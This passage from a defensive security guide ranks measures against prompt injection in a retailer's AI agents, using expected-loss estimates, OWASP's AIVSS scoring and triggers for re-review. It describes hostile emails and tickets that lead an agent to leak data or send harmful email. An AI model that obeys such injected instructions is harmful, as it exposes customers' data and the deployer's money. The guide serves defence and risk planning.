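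This agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Suppose it faces the same threat as the support agent on path A: 200 hostile emails a year, a 0.5% success rate and a loss of $200,000 per success. The only restriction the director will accept is moving payroll and legal emails to another mailbox. That takes three days and reduces the loss by 5%, which saves about $3,300 per day of work if done first. A more robust model saves $20,000 per day of work, so this time it comes first.

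| Order | Measure | Days | Saved per day | Expected yearly loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a more robust model | 8 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | Red-team the agent and fix what fails | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | Move payroll and legal emails | 3 | $333 | $19,000 |

Model choice and red-teaming should now get most of the review time. But after 21 days of work, the mailbox agent's expected loss is still $19,000 a year, while three days on the support agent's query limit reduced path A's expected loss to $500. With ten times as many hostile messages, the expected loss would be $190,000 for the mailbox agent and $5,000 for the support agent.

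The new ranking depends on the agent's ability to send email without approval. Under Meta's Rule of Two, it would need a person's approval or another reliable check. Suppose the retailer can build an approval step in three days. In Anthropic's tests, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the director catches the same share of harmful emails, building the step first saves about $9,100 a day, and model choice should still come before it. If she catches half, the step saves about $33,000 a day and should come first. The retailer should therefore measure how many she catches before it spends 18 days on the model and red-teaming.

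The retailer could also decide to give the agent less to do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes an economic model in which a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, $\alpha$, and how much to spend on security, $d$, at the same time. Its expected security loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\times\lambda\alpha\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the capability of the AI and $\lambda$ reflects the security environment. The fraction is the chance of a breach, and the rest is the loss if there is one. If $\alpha$ and $d$ start out equal and the firm doubles $\alpha$ without spending more on security, its expected loss becomes about 2.7 times as large, because wider deployment raises both the chance and the size of a loss. This follows from the form of the equation and isn't a measurement of real firms. But it is a reason to ask the director how much she would lose if the agent only drafted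 replies, before the retailer spends a month securing one that sends them.

### Severity scores as an alternative

Some deployers may prefer a published scoring system, such as OWASP's AIVSS for agents, to their own estimates in dollars. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026.

AIVSS starts with a flaw's severity on CVSS, the ten-point scale used in public vulnerability records. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, such as its autonomy, the power of its tools and whether it remembers anything between sessions. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. If $C$ is the CVSS severity and $F$ is the sum of the factors, the score is

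$$\left[C + (10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

$T$ is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 1 if attackers are already using it. $M$ ranges from 1 for no effective safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP gives the example of an attacker who gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a CVSS severity of 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the final score is 7.1 (High). When most of the score comes from the agent's capabilities, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on patching the flaw. The retailer reached a similar conclusion about path A from its own estimates.

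However, the scores don't show how the retailer should divide thirty days, because they leave out how often an event happens and how long a fix takes. OWASP warns against averaging scores or reading the distance between two of them as a difference in financial loss, and tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equal. Seven of its ten worked examples fall in the Critical band, so an organisation with all ten problems would have seven joint first priorities.

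The score also falls much less than the expected loss when a strong limit is added. Suppose the retailer gives the injection flaw in path A a CVSS severity of 7.0 and its agent a factor sum of 5. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards, the score is 8.5. If the query limit lowers the tool factor by half a point and counts as a strong safeguard, the score falls to 5.6, while the expected loss falls from $200,000 to $500. Rescoring the flaw for the smaller leak would lower the score further, but $M$ alone can reduce it by at most a third. OWASP calls that maximum provisional and plans to revise it with data from real deployments.

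AIVSS is more useful for deciding which of several agents to review first. OWASP suggests classifying each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk and using the class to set how much testing it gets before release. The ten factors can also help the retailer look for missing paths. For example, the memory factor might lead the retailer to ask whether one customer's ticket can affect how the agent treats the next customer.

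### How wrong the numbers can be

The retailer got figures like $66,500 a day by multiplying guesses, though they look like measurements. Someone who likes red-teaming could choose different guesses and put it first.

Many of these guesses don't affect the comparison between measures on the same path. The query limit takes three days and removes 99.75% of path A's loss, or about 33% per day. The more robust model takes eight days and removes 80%, or 10% per day. The query limit removes more per day whether attackers send 20 tickets a year or 2,000.

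The retailer needs rough estimates of frequency and loss to compare measures on different paths. It can test the plan by changing one estimate at a time, using a factor of ten for the estimates it is least sure of. In the table below, the columns for the three limits show how much each limit would save per day if put in place first. The last column shows how much a more robust model would save per day once all three limits are in place.

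| Changed estimate | Query limit | Refund cap | Narrower token | More robust model, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $66,500 | $19,800 | $9,500 | $50 |
| 20 hostile tickets a year instead of 200 | $6,650 | $19,800 | $9,500 | $5 |
| 2,000 hostile tickets a year | $665,000 | $19,800 | $9,500 | $500 |
| A tenth as many bulk refund mistakes | $66,500 | $1,980 | $9,500 | $50 |
| A tenth of the chance of a vendor breach | $66,500 | $19,800 | $950 | $50 |
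| Query limit leaves a loss of $20,000 per success | $60,000 | $19,800 | $9,500 | $2,000 |

The same three measures belong in the first seven days in every row, although their order changes. The last row most affects what the retailer should do afterwards. If a successful attack can still cost $20,000 with the query limit in place, a more robust model saves $2,000 per day of review. A day of review costs $800, so the work is worthwhile if the remaining loss is above $8,000 per successful attack. The retailer should therefore put more effort into checking what the agent can still reach than into refining its guess about the number of hostile tickets.

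The formula also overstates the expected loss from path A if a second theft of the same table costs little. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 63%, so counting only the first theft lowers the expected loss from $200,000 to about $127,000, which doesn't change the plan either.

The order could change if the query limit takes longer to build than estimated. If it took more than about ten days, the more robust model would save more per day of work and go first. But the query limit would later make most of the work on the model redundant, so the retailer should probably still build the query limit first. Before starting any measure, it should check whether a slower one further down the list would replace it.

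The test can't reveal a path missing from the list, so the retailer keeps eight days for finding more paths. It also can't correct for people who adjust their guesses to get the ranking they want. Two people could write down their ranges separately, before anyone calculates the savings, and then discuss only the differences that would change the plan.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

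The estimates describe the agent on one date. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after a material change to the system or the threats against it, and at scheduled intervals. It also advises looking at how components interact. For the retailer, this could mean the following:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new argument for an existing tool | The interface review, including combinations with other tools |
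| Wider permissions, or new kinds of data in the database | The estimate of loss per success, and the tests of the limits |
| A new model, model version or system prompt | The saved attacks and honest test tickets |
| A new source of outside text, such as product reviews | The list of paths, and injection tests through that source |
| Memory that lasts between tickets | Tests of whether one customer can affect another's ticket |
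| A new vendor, or a vendor's new supplier | The token inventory and the token's permissions |
| A large rise in tickets or refunds | The yearly loss estimates |
| An incident, a near miss or a newly published attack on a similar agent | The affected path, starting with whether each limit would have held |
| Three months without any of these | A check that the list of paths is still complete |

Some software changes too often for a person to review every release. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects in an OWASP survey release updates at least daily, and that one averaged a release every eight hours. The retailer can run its automated tests on every update and have a person review any update that adds a tool, a permission or an outside connection.

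It should also wait before installing routine updates. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, which connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A three-day wait would have kept it out. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait that long, so someone on duty should be able to read the change and run the tests the same day.
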